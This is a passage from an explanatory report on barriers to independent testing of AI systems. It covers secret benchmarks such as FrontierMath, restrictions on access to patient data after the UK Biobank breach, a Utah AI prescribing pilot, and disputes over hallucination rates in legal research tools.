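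The comparison with school exams has limits, because students forget most of what they read, while a developer's server can store every question. The face recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology are a closer precedent. Companies submit their algorithms, and the institute runs them on images the companies never see and publishes detailed results. This arrangement depends on companies handing over their software and on the tester having no commercial interest in the results.

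### What secrecy costs

Private testers often have commercial interests. Bansal and Maini describe Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on its private SEAL tests. Such a company has a reason to design tests that favor its customers, and outsiders who cannot see the questions are unlikely to notice.

Bias can arise even if everyone behaves honestly. Experts who write training answers pass their preferences on to a model, and the same experts may later judge its work. Bansal and Maini simulated this with two imaginary companies, using GPT-4o as one company's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the other's. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on each company's answers to 10,000 instructions, then had GPT-4o and Claude compare the two copies' responses to 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time,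 while Claude preferred that copy only 39.1% of the time.

The experiment can't show which judge was closer to the truth, and human experts may differ less than two AI models do. But the concern applies to professional fields. If a vendor and an evaluator hire physicians through the same supplier, the same physicians could shape a discharge-summary tool and then score it.

FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, shows how secrecy can hide a developer's role in a test. The research organization Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI and announced it in November 2024 without disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing that involvement without OpenAI's permission, and that many contributing mathematicians had not known about the arrangement.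 OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. Epoch can test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

OpenAI can also see most of the test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the company had access to all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, with solutions. Epoch held out the rest. In a statement on the LessWrong forum page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that even with a planned set of 50 held-out problems, OpenAI would have the questions and lack only the solutions. A company in that position could pay mathematicians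 to solve them.

The scores show no clear sign that OpenAI trained on the problems. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions were available to OpenAI and 42% of those whose solutions were not. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern in the hardest tier for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% and 50%. The held-out problems in that tier may be easier. Because solutions to only 53 of the easier problems were held out, a gap there would need to reach roughly 15 points to be distinguishable from chance, so this check could miss modest inflation.

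Secrecy also limits who can find mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes affected 42% of the problems and came about a year and a half after the benchmark was first announced. Epoch did find the errors and publish the totals, but outsiders can inspect only 12 of the benchmark's problems and have to take the other corrections on trust.

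Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many academic fields, was easier to check because its organizers published a large set of questions with answers, though they kept others private. In 2025, the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse compared the public chemistry and biology answers with the scientific literature and reported that published evidence contradicted nearly 30% of the answers to questions without images. Some of those answers may be defensible, since papers can be wrong too, but anyone can look up a disputed question and argue about its answer.

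The way the organizers chose questions may have contributed to the problem. Wohnig and colleagues criticize them for keeping only questions that five selected models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Such a filter also tends to keep questions whose reference answers are wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as failing.

Wrong reference answers can hide differences between models. Cruz and Aji describe GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the public mathematics set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

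The broadest case for openness is *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which calls for evaluators to publish each question, the model's answer, its score and the test conditions, not only the total score. The paper presents OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. It also uses such data to identify MMLU questions that models with better overall scores were no more likely, and sometimes less likely, to answer correctly than weaker ones. This pattern can indicate an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer.

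They also examined a set of 1,000 short logic puzzles about which animals fear which others. The puzzles fell into three groups that closely matched their correct answers. The answer to all 240 puzzles in one group was "sheep", and the answer to nearly all of those in another was "wolf". Some of the differences between models therefore seem to come from a tendency to name particular animals, although the puzzles are supposed to measure deduction. A total score would not have revealed this.

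The same authors respond to the concern about contamination by arguing that a public record of test questions would help developers remove them from training data and help outsiders investigate suspected leaks. The first benefit depends on developers wanting to remove the questions. But the authors accept held-out questions, access for verified users and release after a delay, so their position is fairly close to that of people who support sealed exams.

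### Which parts can stay hidden

The case for secrecy is strongest for the questions and reference answers, and only while the test is in use. It doesn't justify hiding who paid for the test or who has seen it, because knowing those facts can't raise a model's score.

| Part of the test | While the test is in use | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reference answers and case-specific criteria | Hide | An independent review of a sample, then publication of retired items |
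| General scoring method and weights | Publish | Enough detail to judge what a score means |
| How the owner chose the cases and experts | Publish | Selection rules and any filtering by model |
| Funding, ownership and access | Publish | Names of everyone who can see questions or answers |
| Each model's result on each question | Delay or restrict | Access for independent reviewers, then full release |
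| Versions of a model that the developer tried on the test | Publish | A count and all their scores |

The second row departs from Truong and colleagues, who would hide scoring thresholds and the formula for the total. They point out that developers can optimize for Chatbot Arena's public ranking formula. But in professional work, the loss from hiding such rules seems greater. A hospital cannot interpret a score of 80% unless it knows whether a dangerous dose counts more than a clumsy sentence. It is good if knowing the rules makes developers work harder to avoid dangerous doses, as long as they have not seen the test cases.

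Results on individual questions are less straightforward to publish. An evaluator could list them under code numbers without the text, and outsiders could still spot questions on which strong models did worse than weak ones. But they could not tell why, and they would have missed the problem with the animal puzzles. Publishing these results could also leak answers, because a developer whose servers handled the test may have kept the questions, and a list of which answers were right would give it part of the answer key.

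A published hash can prove that nobody altered the questions, but not that the reference answers are correct. Someone independent of both the owner and the developer has to check the answers, preferably before the first model is tested. Material that must stay closed, such as patient records or hazardous biological data, can't be checked after publication, so the reviewer needs access to the cases wherever their owner keeps them.

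## Medicine: who can test AI on real patient records

To test an AI model on patient records, an evaluator has to either send the records to the model or run the model where the hospital keeps them, and then export the scores. Privacy rules can block any of these steps, even when the people who wrote the rules were mainly worried about training.

Tests on real records were rare when language models first came into medicine. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review in *JAMA*, covered 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The most common subject was medical knowledge (44.5%), which researchers often tested with licensing exam questions. Only one study (0.2%) looked at writing prescriptions.

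Closed records probably explain only part of this. Exam questions are free and come with answers, so a researcher short of time might choose them even with access to hospital records. The review also ends in early 2024, so it is a poor guide to current practice. The Dutch and Stanford tests of discharge summaries and the audit of the Kenyan clinics all used real records, but each depended on an organization that held the records and allowed their use.

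### What one hospital's records revealed

An older case shows what such an organization can find. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to many US hospitals, supplied a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, which was not a language model, calculated a risk score from data already in a patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results.

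Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked those scores at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They used the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert level the team studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total.

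Timing accounted for much of the gap. When the team also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. By then clinicians may already have noticed the illness and ordered tests or drugs, so they learn less from a high score. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as a customer would before using it. That objection is fair for the alert level, but adjusting that level alone would not change the AUC.

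Michigan's researchers could do this because they had each score, its time and the patient's outcome in one place. An outside evaluator would have had only Epic's figures. The result comes from one academic hospital, and the model may have done better or worse elsewhere. Finding out would require the same kind of records from other hospitals.

### Sending records to an outside model

Evaluators without access to a hospital's records often use MIMIC, the collection of hospital records that Dua and colleagues used. Access is fairly open by medical standards. According to MIMIC's instructions, a researcher must take a course in human subjects research, get approval as a credentialed user and sign a data use agreement. PhysioNet, the platform that distributes the records, allows their use only for scientific research and forbids users to share access with anyone.

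The ban on sharing matters because many commercial models run only on their developers' servers. PhysioNet told researchers in *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) that they could not paste records into ChatGPT or send them to OpenAI through an API, the connection that lets one program use another. It suggested a Microsoft service instead, provided they opted out of human review.

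PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) sets the current conditions. PhysioNet strongly recommends models that researchers run on their own machines. Anyone who uses a cloud service has to verify that the provider will not keep the data, train on it or let employees read it. PhysioNet warns that a service advertising "zero data retention" may still fall short because of internal logging. It does not vouch for any provider and tells researchers to avoid services whose practices they cannot fully verify.

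These conditions hardly affect an evaluator testing a model that anyone can download. They are a much bigger problem for testing a commercial product, because the evaluator has to trust what the developer says about what happens on its servers and is responsible if it is wrong. A large hospital may be able to negotiate terms and inspect the arrangements, but a university group usually has to accept whatever settings the provider offers.

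The rule that protects patients also protects the test from contamination, because a provider that keeps no records cannot train on them later. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), evaluators who turn the records into test cases should publish those cases on the platform under the original agreement. Other credentialed researchers can then repeat the test, while the cases stay off the open web.

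The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is stricter with controlled-access genomic data, which it releases only to approved researchers for approved purposes. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), putting such data into a public AI tool breaches the user's agreement, with no exception for services that promise to delete the data. The ban is on public tools, so it may not apply to a private copy of a model inside the researcher's approved system.

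NIH also restricts generative models trained on the data. An approved researcher may train one with NIH's permission, but may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep it after the project closes. NIH is concerned that a model can memorize parts of its training data and later reproduce them. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) describes the limits as a temporary pause while the agency works out longer-term guidance.

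This closes off the model as well as the data to independent evaluators. Suppose a university team trains a model to predict disease from genomes and reports that it is 90% accurate. An outsider wanting to test it on patients from another country cannot simply ask for a copy. The team cannot retest the model either after the project ends, unless NIH renews the project. In December 2025, NIH (2025) asked for comments on a broader policy that would harmonize its requirements for protecting research participants' data.

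### The UK Biobank listings

The most disruptive new restriction followed a data breach unrelated to AI testing. UK Biobank is a charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed the charity to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba.

UK Biobank's Oversight Committee found that staff had identified more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers (UK Biobank, 2026). Most offered either analysis help or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' individual records. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) said that at least one of the three datasets appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The records did not include names, addresses or telephone numbers.

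The committee traced the data to approved research projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, hospitals said someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank's online platform already blocked downloads of the original participant data, but researchers could export their own results, and nobody checked whether the exported files still contained individual records. The charity believes the people involved altered the data before exporting it.

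Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but it has limited means of confirming this. The committee acknowledges that its account relies heavily on what the hospitals said. Its independent risk expert notes that UK Biobank might never have learned of the listings without the tip.

UK Biobank suspended the platform for everyone on 23 April and emailed 28,582 researchers. It banned the institutions it considered responsible and accepted nine recommendations, including an outside security review, a dedicated security team and checks on every file that leaves the platform. UK Biobank estimated that checking files manually would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is also buying an automated system.

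The charity first told researchers to expect access again in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a phased reopening from September. Researchers would not be able to download results at first, with limited manual checking to follow later in the year and an automated system by early 2027. On 10 September, users were still reporting no news. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the charity would reopen in phases and vet researchers and institutions more fully. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, describes the dataset as reopening in stages.

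Downloaded copies are harder to control. Until 2024, approved researchers could download most of the data to their own computers, and about 1,500 institutions had permission to do so. The committee found that around 700 had not confirmed deleting the data after their agreements expired.

### What the breach changed for evaluators

The suspension's effect depended on the kind of AI an evaluator wanted to test. Evaluators who relied on UK Biobank's platform to test models that predict disease from measurements, scans or genes lost access for months. The suspension did not affect testing of tools that draft discharge summaries, which requires the free text in clinical notes. UK Biobank does not give researchers that text because it could identify people.

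Some of the new controls could also make tests harder after the reopening. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* mentions controls on uploads from untrusted sources, which may affect an evaluator who uploads someone else's model. A table of scores should be easy to approve, but it would have to wait for the same output check as everything else. UK Biobank will not release newly linked health outcome data, including family doctors' records, until the new security measures are in place. Evaluators could use those records to see what happened to a patient after a model made its prediction.

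Large models may also need more computing power than UK Biobank's platform has. *Applying for a data access exemption* allows temporary downloads in such cases, but the committee now wants projects with these exemptions to move onto the platform and delete their copies. Unless the platform gets more computing power, some tests of large models may not be able to run there.

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* spells out terms already in its standard agreement, so in that respect its rules predate the breach report's recommendations. The rules bar researchers from putting individual records into public generative models. Researchers may share a model trained on the data only if it can't reproduce those records or generate equivalent ones. The committee, like NIH, is concerned that someone could prompt a trained model to repeat its training data.

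That concern applies much more to training than to testing. Testing doesn't have to change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so a model can be tested inside a secure system without carrying patient data out. The risk returns if the model runs on an outside server that keeps the inputs.

Not every data holder makes this distinction. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) combines data from long-running population studies in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system from which users cannot copy sensitive data. Under UK LLC's policy, last updated in May 2026, researchers may use AI methods inside the system but may not bring in a model that has had any training. They also may not take any model out, because UK LLC says a model's weights might contain participants' data.

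UK LLC's rules are currently the clearest case of a restriction that harms evaluators more than some developers. The rules allow a team to build a small model from scratch, but they prevent an evaluator from bringing in a finished product to test, because the product is a trained model. UK LLC says it will review the policy and will probably allow more to be brought in.

The UK government responded to similar concerns about genomic data in July. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets out how government-funded data holders should decide who gets access, how approved users should work with the data, and what to consider in applications from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) summarizes the expected safeguards as secure environments, controls on international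 access and protective measures based on the Five Safes.

The Five Safes are a common framework for research on sensitive data. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* lists them as trained researchers, appropriate projects, less identifiable data, a secure setting and checks on results before release. An independent evaluator could meet all five. But a foreign evaluator may face extra questions, and many AI products are sold in several countries. The guidance covers genomic data, so it doesn't determine whether a hospital can let an outsider test a tool on ordinary clinical notes.

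Much of what looks like a recent wave of closure is older law and contract that data holders have applied to AI.

| Data | Older restriction | What is newer |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC hospital records | Users may not share access with third parties | Specific instructions for AI services in 2023, revised in 2025 |
| NIH controlled-access genomic data | Only approved users may have the data | Limits since 2025 on sharing and keeping trained generative models |
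| UK Biobank | An approved project and a signed agreement; platform-only access for most new projects since 2024 | Suspension in April 2026, then output checks, upload controls and stricter vetting |
| Hospital notes | Confidentiality and data protection law | Little in the cases above; access still depends mainly on the hospital |

The last row matters most for tools that write or summarize notes. Outsiders had trouble getting recent hospital notes long before anyone tried to sell UK Biobank data, and reversing every restriction from 2025 and 2026 would not give them access to those notes.

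### The case for privacy

Removing names often doesn't make a medical record anonymous. Suppose a dataset covers 500,000 people, and one in 60 of them shares a certain woman's sex and year of birth. That leaves about 8,300 records. If 1% of people go into hospital in any given month, a neighbour who also knows the month of one of her admissions can narrow the list to about 83. Knowing the month of a second admission would narrow it to about one.

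The example treats the two admissions as independent. In practice, people who have been in hospital once are more likely to go back, so more than one record might remain. But a rare diagnosis could identify her without any dates. Clinical notes are even riskier because they may mention a job, a relative or an accident that was in the local news.

UK Biobank says it knows of no participant who has been re-identified without their own help in the 14 years since researchers first gained access. This is some reassurance, but anyone who had re-identified a participant would have little reason to announce it. The Oversight Committee says the field lacks hard evidence about the risk, and it wants outside research that takes newer AI models into account.

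The harm is also difficult to undo. Patients cannot replace a leaked medical history the way the owners of a leaked evaluation set can pay for a new one. Volunteers who feel misled may also leave a study or refuse to join the next one, which would eventually leave evaluators with less data too. By 22 May, 158 UK Biobank participants had confirmed their withdrawal because of the incident, a tiny share of the roughly 425,000 whom the charity could contact. Another 109 had asked about withdrawing but had not yet decided.

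medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, argues that institutions too often make promises to patients and then work around them. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it objects to researchers using AI as an excuse to relax the rules. It wants the health service to respect every patient's choice to opt out and to show patients how it uses their data. It also points out that records described as "de-identified" can still be personal data.

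Its main example is a project that trained a model on patient records inside a secure environment run by NHS England. According to medConfidential, the project had not requested any checks on outputs before NHS England paused it for breaking the rules, so nothing should have left the environment. The group asks what evidence the team could have had for its public claims of success. If that account is right, requesting a checked release of test results would have both complied with the privacy rules and given outsiders something to assess.

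In *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, medConfidential makes a related complaint that UK Biobank changed the meaning of the Five Safes. The Oversight Committee's report does describe "safe outputs" as a review of researchers' publications, whereas the official definition requires someone to screen outputs and approve them as non-disclosive. The difference is important because reading a published paper won't reveal that a researcher has also taken out a file of individual records.

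medConfidential argues that safety tests can still take place inside a secure environment, and that the findings should leave it while the model stays. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, reach a compatible conclusion from the UK Biobank case. They attribute the problem to the uncontrolled movement of data after approval, not to sharing or international collaboration as such, and call for oversight that continues after a researcher gets access.

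There is more room for agreement than the restrictions suggest. Most of the privacy objections are to copies of records that nobody can track and to models that may contain patient data. A supervised test on a few hundred records, done properly, creates neither. But UK LLC's ban on bringing in models prevents the kind of test that medConfidential recommends.

Consent is a harder issue than security, because a patient may object to any use of her records, even in a careful test on a secure system. If patients who opt out differ from those who don't, a tool could look safe on the remaining records but fail on the missing ones. Evaluators could at least report this gap if the data holder is allowed to release totals by age, sex and ethnicity for the missing patients.

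### Utah's prescribing pilot

New expert data also comes from the use of AI itself. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how physicians will check it. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and supervision loosens in stages:

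1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, they check a weekly sample.

Each review produces a record of what the AI recommended and whether a physician agreed. In 2024, Bedi and colleagues found only one study of language models writing prescriptions, so even a few hundred such judgments would be useful.

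They can support only modest claims, however. If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: with no errors in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% limit is roughly 3/*n*. A rare but serious mistake could easily still be undetected when the weekly samples begin.

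A physician's approval is also weaker ground truth than the patient's outcome. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may accept a choice they would not have made themselves, much as one emergency physician left an invented splint in a draft note. To judge whether the prescription was right, an evaluator would need to know whether the patient had acne, whether it cleared and whether the patient had a bad reaction.

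The physicians' reviews are most useful to Nolla, which can use them to improve its system, and to Utah, which has to decide whether to let the pilot continue. Patients, other states and competing developers also have an interest in them. If only Nolla and Utah's officials see the reviews, everyone else will have to rely on whatever summary those two publish, as hospitals once relied on Epic's figures for sepsis.

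Publishing useful results would not require patients' photographs or names. Utah could ask for the number of cases at each stage, the number of disagreements, the reasons for them and any later harm. It could also let an independent reviewer check a sample of the underlying records. Acne treatment is a comparatively low-risk area in which to set that precedent. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, where an undetected mistake could do much more harm.

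## Law: who can test legal AI

Michigan's researchers could check Epic's sepsis model because their hospital held both the model's scores and the patients' outcomes. There have been few such tests in law. *There is no free benchmark*, a July 2026 article in *PNAS* by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, concludes that the public knows very little about how well commercial legal AI performs. Westlaw, LexisNexis and newer companies such as Harvey sell tools that answer legal research questions in ordinary language. A buyer can't look up how often these tools invent law, refuse to answer or accept a mistaken premise, or whether they do worse on criminal procedure than on securities law.

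The lack of information also affects oversight. US lawyers have a professional duty to understand the benefits and risks of the technology they use, which is hard without error rates for particular products. Many courts have responded to invented citations by making lawyers disclose any use of AI, however reliable the tool. Guha and colleagues suggest that courts may have adopted these blunt rules because they knew too little about specific products to write better ones.

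The article is an argument about institutions and contains no new measurements. *PNAS* accepted it in October 2025, so it also leaves out more recent tests.

### Who could run the tests

Guha and colleagues consider four groups that could test legal AI and publish the results. Vendors have the money, the engineers and unlimited access to their own products, but they also want to sell them. A vendor can choose easy tasks, or report an average that hides a weak area. Paxton AI, for example, advertised more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task in its test was to identify whether one case had explicitly overruled another, which a simple word-counting program can do almost perfectly. Even an honest vendor may choose the wrong questions, because confidentiality can prevent it from seeing how clients use its tool.

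Law firms know what lawyers ask and have the files to build realistic tests. But a firm that finds out which tool works best has an advantage over its competitors, so it has a reason to keep the result to itself. Many firms also lack staff who can judge a vendor's figures, whereas hospitals often have large IT departments.

Academics know how to run a fair comparison and have no product to sell, but they lack client files, money and often access to the tools. Publication rules usually require them to release their test data, which can then end up in the training data of the models being tested. Journals also give more credit for creating a new test than for rerunning last year's test on this year's products, although buyers need reruns at least as much.

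Bar associations, state courts and government agencies have a public mandate and could try to test products across the whole market, but most lack the technical staff and budget. A federal body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology has testing experience but might struggle to write good questions about state law. Current rules also mostly govern how lawyers use AI, so vendors don't have to submit their products to anyone for testing.

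Legal questions are expensive to answer, whoever does the testing. A chest X-ray that shows pneumonia does so wherever the patient lives, but the correct answer to a question about eviction can differ between counties and change from one year to the next. The United States has roughly 3,100 counties. If a lawyer took half an hour to settle each of 20 eviction questions in every county, the reference answers would take 31,000 hours and cost $4.65 million at $150 an hour. Many counties share the same rules, so an evaluator could sample counties rather than cover them all, but some answers would still need updating whenever the law changed.

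This cost affects what evaluators measure. In their 2024 chapter, Guha and colleagues explain that most tests of legal AI use multiple-choice or classification questions because a computer can mark them. Picking the right option doesn't show that a model can find the relevant rule and apply it to the facts, which is most of what a lawyer would want to know.

### Client files, court decisions and closed products

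Attorney–client privilege generally protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court. Lawyers also have a broader duty of confidentiality, which covers most of what they learn while representing a client. A firm that gave a client's memo to an outside evaluator could breach that duty. In some circumstances it could also lose the privilege, and an opponent in a lawsuit could then demand the memo. The client can consent to sharing the memo but usually has little to gain from it.

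As with medical records, removing names from a legal memo may not hide whom it is about. The facts make the memo worth testing on, but people in the industry may recognize a merger or a dispute from those facts alone. Law has no collection of client files as widely used as the MIMIC hospital records. Evaluators can use briefs filed in court and contracts that companies file with securities regulators, but these finished documents leave out the private advice, abandoned arguments and earlier drafts, which are a large part of the work that firms now give to AI.

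Court decisions are public in principle, but Guha and colleagues point out that only a few legal search companies offer comprehensive access to US cases, statutes and regulations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, as having long held a virtual duopoly.

An evaluator needs these databases to write questions and to check answers. For example, a tool may cite a real case that a later court has overruled. Lawyers normally detect this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. The best known are KeyCite, from Thomson Reuters, and Shepard's, from LexisNexis. An evaluator who relies on them is taking ground truth from the companies whose AI they are testing. That ground truth is also imperfect, as Guha and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of citators that found significant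 disagreement and some "egregious errors".

The third barrier is access to the products. Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, but many vendors sell legal tools only to law firms and other institutions. When Magesh and colleagues tested legal tools in 2024, they had to paste in each question by hand, and they found that start-ups such as Harvey restricted access even more than the two big companies.

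A licence to use a legal AI system may not include permission to test it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up that offered a prominent law school a licence for its new platform on terms that forbade any "test or review" of the system. The school, which had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee, negotiated the removal of the restriction at the last minute. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school may have had more bargaining power than it expected, or that the clause may have been standard text that the company put in every contract.

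If the clause was standard, other customers may have accepted it without noticing. But this is one case with an unnamed school and company, so it isn't enough to establish how common such clauses are. A US federal agency would have had firmer grounds to refuse, because White House procurement guidance tells agencies to make sure their contracts let them test AI used in high-stakes or public-facing work. The guidance doesn't cover private law schools or law firms, and a future administration could withdraw it.

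### The dispute over Westlaw's research tool

Magesh and colleagues set out to measure how often legal research tools hallucinate, or present false information as fact. They wanted to include AI-Assisted Research, the main AI tool in Westlaw. Ho, who also worked on the study, told LawSites that the team had asked for access three times but had not received it (*Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024).

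The first version of the study, in May 2024, therefore tested Ask Practical Law AI, a narrower Thomson Reuters product that searches guides and templates. Critics objected that this was the wrong tool for the questions. Thomson Reuters made the same objection in *AI on Trial* and said it had pointed the team to the right product and provided access in the days before publication. The researchers tested that product between 23 and 27 May and updated their results.

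The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly in March, before running the main test, so they could not later choose the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 were about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

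Legal experts first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. If an answer was correct, they then checked whether its citations supported it. An answer counted as hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

A fourth expert then scored 48 of the answers without seeing the original scores, and agreed with them on 85.4%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also reported Cohen's kappa, (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance. Their value of 0.77 implies that *c* was about 37%. The scoring was therefore fairly consistent, although all four experts followed the same written rules and could share any bias in them.

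Westlaw's tool answered 42% of the questions accurately, gave incomplete answers to 25% and hallucinated on 33%. Many of its errors were hard to spot. In one answer, it cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court had held. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, did better: 65% of its answers were accurate and 17% contained hallucinations. Length may explain part of the difference, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which gave Westlaw more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at the same rate per word, its 17% would have risen to about 26%. This rough estimate suggests that length doesn't explain the whole gap.

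In June 2024, Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed very different results, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, wrote for the company that the tool was about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". Guha and colleagues say this was the first time the company had given its own error rate.

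| | Magesh and colleagues | Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 202, in four described categories | "Hundreds", of the types customers ask |
| Scoring | One expert per answer, with a sample scored again | Two lawyers per answer, with a senior lawyer settling disagreements |
| What counts as an error | A false statement or a citation that doesn't support the claim | Not explained in the reply |
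| Result | 42% accurate, 33% hallucinated, 25% incomplete | About 90% accurate |
| Released for checking | Half the questions, with answers and scores | No questions, answers or scores with the reply |

The 33% and the remaining 10% in the company's figure may not measure the same thing, although people usually compare them. If the company counted incomplete answers as inaccurate, its 10% should be compared with the 58% of answers in the academic test that were hallucinated or incomplete.

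Dahn's main explanation was that the researchers had used types of question that Westlaw's tool rarely or never receives. This could account for the overall hallucination rate of 33%, but it doesn't fit the results by question type. The obvious candidates are the 52 questions that contained false premises or asked for simple facts. If the tool had hallucinated on all 52 and on 10% of the other 150, the total would have been 67 out of 202, or 33%. But Magesh and colleagues found that the tool handled false premises well, and that hallucinations were also common on general research questions.

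Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error on 202 questions gives a range of about 27% to 40%. The academic questions may have been harder than everyday ones within each category. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose, and they say their figure doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary use. The company may also have defined errors more narrowly or graded more leniently.

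Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right without the company's test data. An independent reviewer could settle much of the dispute by scoring the company's questions and answers under the academic rules. Customers' questions might reveal something about their clients, which would be a good reason not to publish them, but the company could still publish its scoring rules or show the data to a reviewer who had agreed to keep it confidential. In his reply, Dahn said there was a clear need for third-party evaluation.

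LexisNexis also disputed its result. It told LawSites that its own analysis had found a much lower rate of hallucination, and that it tuned its models with hundreds of thousands of answers rated by its legal experts. By comparison, academic researchers had 202 questions. The difference supports the argument that vendors hold far more expert feedback than the people trying to check them, but it doesn't prove that vendors report their data selectively.

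The figures are now old, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters promoted its own AI model, Thomson, with comments from academics who had tried it. One said that Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude had all answered his difficult corporate tax questions correctly. These comments show that some academics can now get access, but the company chose which comments to publish.

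Much of the critical evidence also comes from one group at Stanford. Ho is an author of the test, the *PNAS* article and the account of the no-testing clause. Guha has consulted for Casetext, a legal AI company that Thomson Reuters later bought. Neither fact undermines the published scores, half of which others can check, but more work from people with no part in the dispute would be useful.

### Tests that went ahead

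The testing company Vals AI has shown that outsiders can get around some of these barriers. Its first legal report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, including summarizing documents and editing contracts. The tools it tested came from Thomson Reuters, vLex, Harvey and Vecflow, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that eight law firms, four of them anonymous, supplied sample questions and documents. Confidentiality evidently didn't stop them from contributing realistic material.

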